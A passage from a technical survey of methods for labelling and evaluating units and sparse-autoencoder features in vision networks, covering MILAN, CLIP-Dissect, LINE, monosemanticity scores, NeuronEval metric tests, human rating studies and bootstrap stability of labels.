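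Methods that look for what a unit's most activating images have in common will miss such a concept, because it does not appear in those images. Hesse and colleagues propose two ways to find it. One is to generate an image that minimizes the unit's activation, measured before the activation function turns negative values into zero. After that step, a suppressed unit looks the same as one with nothing to respond to. The other is to take images of other classes, such as spaniels, and measure which parts count against "Irish setter". These measurements can be noisy, so a negative value doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence.

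### Sparse autoencoders

The second remedy is to replace the units with new features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of a layer in a larger one:

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}(x-b)),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{dec}\,z+b$$

Here $x$ is the layer's activity for an image or part of an image, and $z$ is a list of feature values, usually much longer than $x$. The activation function $\sigma$ sets many of these values to zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$. The SAE is trained to reconstruct $x$ accurately while keeping most features at zero. If the layer stores its features in superposition, each entry of $z$ will ideally correspond to one of them.

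Like Net2Vec, an SAE works with weighted combinations of units, but it learns its features without labelled concepts, so someone has to name them afterwards. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied SAEs to the early layers of a convolutional network, but most recent work on vision uses transformers, newer networks that process an image as a set of patches.

By one measure, SAE features are much less polysemantic than units. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced the MonoSemanticity score (MS), which averages the similarity between pairs of images, as measured by a separate image model, and gives more weight to pairs in which both images strongly activate the feature. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, the best original unit in each of the five layers tested scored 0.01. The best SAE feature scored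 between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and the SAE. Comparing maximum scores favors larger SAEs, which have more chances to reach a high one. In a fairer comparison, using an SAE with exactly as many features as the layer had units, about 90% of the features scored better than the original units.

When people were shown the top 16 images for each of two features or units, they chose the one with the higher MS as more focused in 79% of cases. But MS inherently favours sparse features. It rescales each unit's activations to between 0 and 1, so almost every image gets some weight in an ordinary unit's score, which moves the score towards the average similarity of the whole dataset. An SAE feature is exactly zero for most images, so those images don't count. Some of the gap between SAE features and ordinary units would therefore appear even if their top images were equally consistent.

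Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a related problem with the average MS, which hardly differed between trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. They used human annotations instead, as in Network Dissection, and matched SAE features to labelled attributes of birds and to objects in everyday scenes. Trained SAEs clearly beat untrained ones on this test. Allowing up to three features per concept, joined by OR, worked better than allowing only one. A concept such as "striped belly" may be split between a feature for stripes and one for bellies, so even SAE features don't always correspond to concepts one to one.

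Klotz and colleagues also edited images to change a single attribute, such as a bird's breast pattern from solid to spotted, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero. Among trained ones, larger SAEs often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. These tests are evidence that SAEs learn real concepts, but because the baseline is an untrained SAE, the tests don't show how much better SAE features are than the network's own units.

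The available measures also give inconsistent results. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared MS with a test in which a language model explains a feature from captions of image patches, then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on other images. The two measures did not correlate across 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset. In this test, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was between 0.02 and 0.43, though vague captions may account for some of the low scores.

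Their MS results also conflict with those from 2025, in which sparser SAEs scored higher. Here, sparser SAEs scored lower for every vision model and dataset. The 2025 formula may be the reason. As written, it divides by the number of image pairs instead of their total weight, which gives any rarely activating feature a score near zero. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes another score, which needs neither concept labels nor a separate model to compare images.

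Tests with people avoid some of these problems. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, showed 377 participants examples of what activated an SAE feature, then asked them to click where it would respond in a new image or to describe it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median click scored between 71 and 86, depending on the vision model. People can learn what many SAE features respond to, at least well enough to locate them. But participants felt most certain when describing the features of DINOv2, the model on which their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least, so their confidence was a poor guide.

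## How to label units without a fixed list of concepts, and how to check the labels

Extending a fixed concept dictionary takes a lot of work, because people have to outline each new concept pixel by pixel. Until they do, a unit that detects the concept gets a wrong label or none. Broden has no dog breeds, for example, so a unit that detects beagles can at best be labeled "dog". Oikarinen and Weng (2022) point out in *CLIP-Dissect* that the 2020 version of Network Dissection, which uses a segmentation model, has the same problem, because someone must annotate the images that train the model.

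### MILAN

MILAN, short for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons", describes units in free text. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. It starts from a unit's exemplar set $E$, here the 15 images that activate the unit most strongly, with masks that mark the active regions. A captioning model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe those regions with the phrase $d$. A language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use the phrase for any unit at all. MILAN takes the captioning model's 50 most probable phrases and picks the one with the highest value of

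$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The second term penalises generic captions. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so subtracting it raises the score, more so for rarer phrases. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.04 for a unit's exemplars and 0.02 for units in general, while for "dog faces" the corresponding probabilities are 0.03 and 0.0005. The captioning model alone would rank "animals" higher. With the second term, the scores are −2.44 for "animals" and −1.99 for "dog faces", so MILAN outputs "dog faces". The weight $\lambda$ is small because a larger weight would also penalise common words such as "the" and make the descriptions ungrammatical.

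Both models learned from human descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues had three people describe what the highlighted regions had in common for each of about 20,000 units from seven vision networks. MILAN still depends on human work, but people write sentences instead of outlining pixels. The trained models can describe units in new networks.

To test this, the researchers trained MILAN on all the networks but one and compared its descriptions of the remaining network with the human ones. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning:

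| Network and training data | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

This comparison favours MILAN, which was trained on the same kind of human-written sentences used as the correct answers. Single words and logical formulas don't closely resemble those sentences, even when they are accurate. Results in *DeViL* (2023) also suggest that the training data matters more than the method. When trained on MILAN's annotations, ClipCap, a captioning model, and DeViL, another method for describing features, both averaged 0.38 on them, against 0.36 for MILAN.

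The people who wrote the human descriptions saw only each unit's top images, so matching their descriptions doesn't show that a generated description fits the unit, as Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) argue in *CoSy*. Hernandez and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check. They also report failures. For example, MILAN described a unit for crowds as "athletes" because MILAN described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region.

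They put more weight on what people can do with the descriptions. In one experiment, they trained a ResNet-18 on ten kinds of object and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. The test images carried a random, usually wrong, class name. The network classified 58.8% of these correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. They switched these units off one by one, starting with those that mattered least to ordinary accuracy. After 13 removals, accuracy on the misleading images had risen by 4.9 points. When they removed units in the same order but ignored the descriptions, accuracy rose by less than one point.

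The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the misleading images to decide how many units to remove. When they chose the number without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. This is still better evidence for the labels than a BERTScore, since it doesn't depend on how anyone would have phrased them.

### CLIP-Dissect

CLIP-Dissect labels units using CLIP, so it needs no outlines or human descriptions of units. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a vector, and training on image-caption pairs brings the vectors of an image and its caption closer together. The dot product of an image's vector and a word's vector then measures how well the word fits the image.

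The method first computes this product for every probing image and every concept, which gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per concept. It then runs the same images through the network under study and averages each unit's activation map to get one number per image. Each unit's label is the concept whose column best matches the unit's numbers.

Oikarinen and Weng tried several ways of measuring the match. Cosine similarity did badly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the unit. The best was SoftWPMI, a variant of the score that MILAN uses. It takes the 100 images that activate the unit most and computes the probability CLIP assigns to a concept for all of them together, giving slightly less weight to lower-ranked images. It then subtracts a term for how well the concept fits the top images of units throughout the layer, which again penalises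 concepts that fit everything. With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the label therefore depends on only 0.2% of them.

In a classifier's final layer, each unit stands for one class, so the correct label is known. CLIP-Dissect labelled 95% of these units correctly in a ResNet-50, but it chose from only the 1,000 ImageNet class names, which always included the correct one. A better test of its merits relative to Network Dissection used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Both methods used Broden's images and concepts, but CLIP-Dissect did not use the annotations. Among the final-layer units whose class appears in Broden, CLIP-Dissect labelled 58% correctly and Network Dissection 44%.

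CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in just under 4 minutes, while MILAN took 55 minutes and Network Dissection took more than 4 hours.

No correct label is known for hidden units, so two evaluators judged the labels of 500 random units against the ten images that activated each unit most. The paper describes the labels as a good match for 65.5% of units, but this figure is an average score that counts "yes" as 1 and "maybe" as 0.5, so answering "maybe" every time would have given 50%. In a larger study on Mechanical Turk, the labels averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale. Random words from the vocabulary averaged 2.61, so part of the 3.57 reflects generous or careless raters.

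CLIP-Dissect's default vocabulary is the 20,000 most common English words. This is still a list, and a unit whose concept needs a phrase will get the nearest word, but users can change the list just by editing a text file. The concept doesn't have to appear in the probing images. With the CIFAR-100 images, which include no dogs, CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units, because CLIP can rank other pictures by how much they resemble a breed. Network Dissection can't do this, because the IoU of an absent concept is zero.

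However, CLIP-Dissect averages each unit's activation map, which discards where in the image the unit responded. Its label can therefore name what usually surrounds a feature instead of the feature itself. It labelled one early-layer unit "zebra" when the unit probably detects stripes, and it failed to identify another unit's response to white backgrounds. Network Dissection uses masks to separate a feature from its surroundings.

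### LINE

LINE can find labels outside its starting list by having a language model suggest them and testing each one on the unit. Zaigrajew and colleagues start with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the unit strongly and five chosen at random. The language model receives these names with their scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator draws five pictures of it, and the concept's score is the unit's average activation on these pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE returns the highest-scoring concept overall.

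For one unit, the starting names included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop arrived at "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of units. The rest got a class name from the starting list, perhaps partly because most of the networks tested were trained on ImageNet or a similar set of categories. The loop can also settle on one of the things a polysemantic unit responds to without testing the others.

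### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Labels that don't come from a fixed list are harder to check, because no dataset has annotations for every phrase. Researchers have used many different scores to check them, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* compares 18 of these in a common framework called NeuronEval. The paper starts with an example of six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit responds to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

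| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a unit activates on exactly the images that contain pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall, which here is the share of the activating images that contain the concept. "Pet" and "dog" both get perfect precision, the share of the concept's images that activate the unit. Only the correct label, "pet", gets a perfect IoU.

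NeuronEval turns these two errors into tests. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the correct concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the concept to random images until it has twice as many labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases, and a score passes a test if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of units. IoU, F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) pass both tests. Recall and AUC fail the extra-labels test.

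AUC fails because most concepts are rare. It is the probability that a random activating image ranks above a random non-activating one on the concept, with ties counting half. If a unit responds to 10 of 10,000 images and a label fits exactly those 10, the AUC is 1. If the label also covers 10 images that don't activate the unit, the AUC falls only to 0.9995, because they are a tiny fraction of the 9,990 non-activating images, but the IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

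Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, but the scores that pass also tended to be better at identifying the right label for units whose function is known, and correlation did best. These results support Network Dissection's choice of IoU as a measure, though not necessarily its thresholds or its dictionary.

The result also affects the AUC scores reported for LINE, but the error is the opposite one. Those scores come from Kopf and colleagues' CoSy benchmark, which generates images of a label and measures how often they activate the unit more than ordinary control images do. This reverses the roles of unit and concept, and NeuronEval lists it separately as "inverse AUC". Inverse AUC passes the extra-labels test but fails the missing-labels test, so it can give high scores to labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, "black poodle" could score as well as "dog". CoSy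 does separate right labels from random ones, with average AUCs of 0.98 and 0.47 on the final layer of a ResNet-18.

Missing labels are hard to avoid with generated images, because nobody has checked the control images for the concept, and some of them will contain it. Those images would lower a correct label's score under any metric that passed the missing-labels test.

LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.82 for INVERT and 0.76 for Describe-and-Dissect. INVERT chooses labels by AUC on labelled images, and Describe-and-Dissect has a language model summarise captions of the image regions that activate the unit. LINE has another advantage on this benchmark because it chooses labels by how strongly generated images activate the unit, and it used the same image generator as CoSy. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other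 methods.

Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add a correlation score that uses real images. LINE again came first overall, with about twice the correlation of CLIP-Dissect but only slightly more than Describe-and-Dissect. A software bug also affected Describe-and-Dissect on the two transformers. On the four convolutional networks, Describe-and-Dissect had a slightly higher average correlation than LINE. LINE's large lead in AUC over Describe-and-Dissect is therefore not good evidence that LINE's labels are better.

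### Human ratings beyond the top images

Most human studies, including the 2017 one, show raters only the images that activate a unit most strongly, so they measure only recall. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, used human raters to estimate the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of its labelled concept across the full ImageNet validation set.

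Having three people check every image would cost about $600 for a single label. The researchers instead sampled 90 images per label, favouring images where the unit was active and the concept was probably present, and then corrected for the uneven sampling. Two raters checked each image. Raters made mistakes about 13% of the time, so the researchers combined the ratings with an estimate from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Testing 100 units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer cost $720 in total.

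| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

Linear Explanations normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, but here it was limited to one. It fits labels to the whole range of activations, which probably explains its lead. MAIA is a language-model agent that can generate and edit images to test hypotheses about a unit. The researchers suspect that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than simpler methods because they focus on the strongest activations and the quality of their results varies more from unit to unit.

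Linear Explanations' first place warrants some caution because Oikarinen and Weng developed both of the top methods, and because this version found its labels with SigLIP, which also contributed to the combined ratings. When the researchers left SigLIP out of the ratings, Linear Explanations still came first on both networks, but Describe-and-Dissect moved ahead of CLIP-Dissect on the ResNet-50.

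Oikarinen and colleagues chose the five methods for human raters using an automated version of the test, in which SigLIP judged the images. Network Dissection and MILAN were not among the five. On the ResNet-50, Network Dissection scored 0.124 and MILAN 0.092, against 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect. MILAN had easily beaten Network Dissection on agreement with sentences written by people, so their ranking depends on the measure. The low scores partly reflect the choice of units. Labeling units in late layers of ImageNet networks requires concepts such as animal species, and the researchers note that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes.

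### Stability

A label should also not depend on which images happened to be in the probing dataset. To test this, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique. It draws images at random from the probing dataset, allowing repeats, until the new dataset is as large as the original, then labels the unit again. After 100 rounds, it counts how often the most common label came up. Both methods worked with Broden's images and concepts:

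| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (a transformer) | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (a newer convolutional network) | 53.7% | 27.8% |

Network Dissection was more stable on two of the three networks, possibly because it uses location. ConvNeXt was a large exception that its use of location cannot explain.

Stable labels can also be inaccurate, since a method that labeled every unit "dog" would be perfectly stable. Network Dissection's labels were the most stable on the ViT-B/16, but it had a correlation of only 0.03 on that network in the automated test of Oikarinen and colleagues. However, that test used a different set of units, and Network Dissection was not designed for transformers.

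The bootstrap can also produce a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. On the ResNet-50, a set needed about two labels per unit to cover 90% of the rounds for Network Dissection, and about three for CLIP-Dissect. Under certain assumptions, including that the dictionary contains the right concept, the researchers can calculate a minimum probability that the set contains it too.
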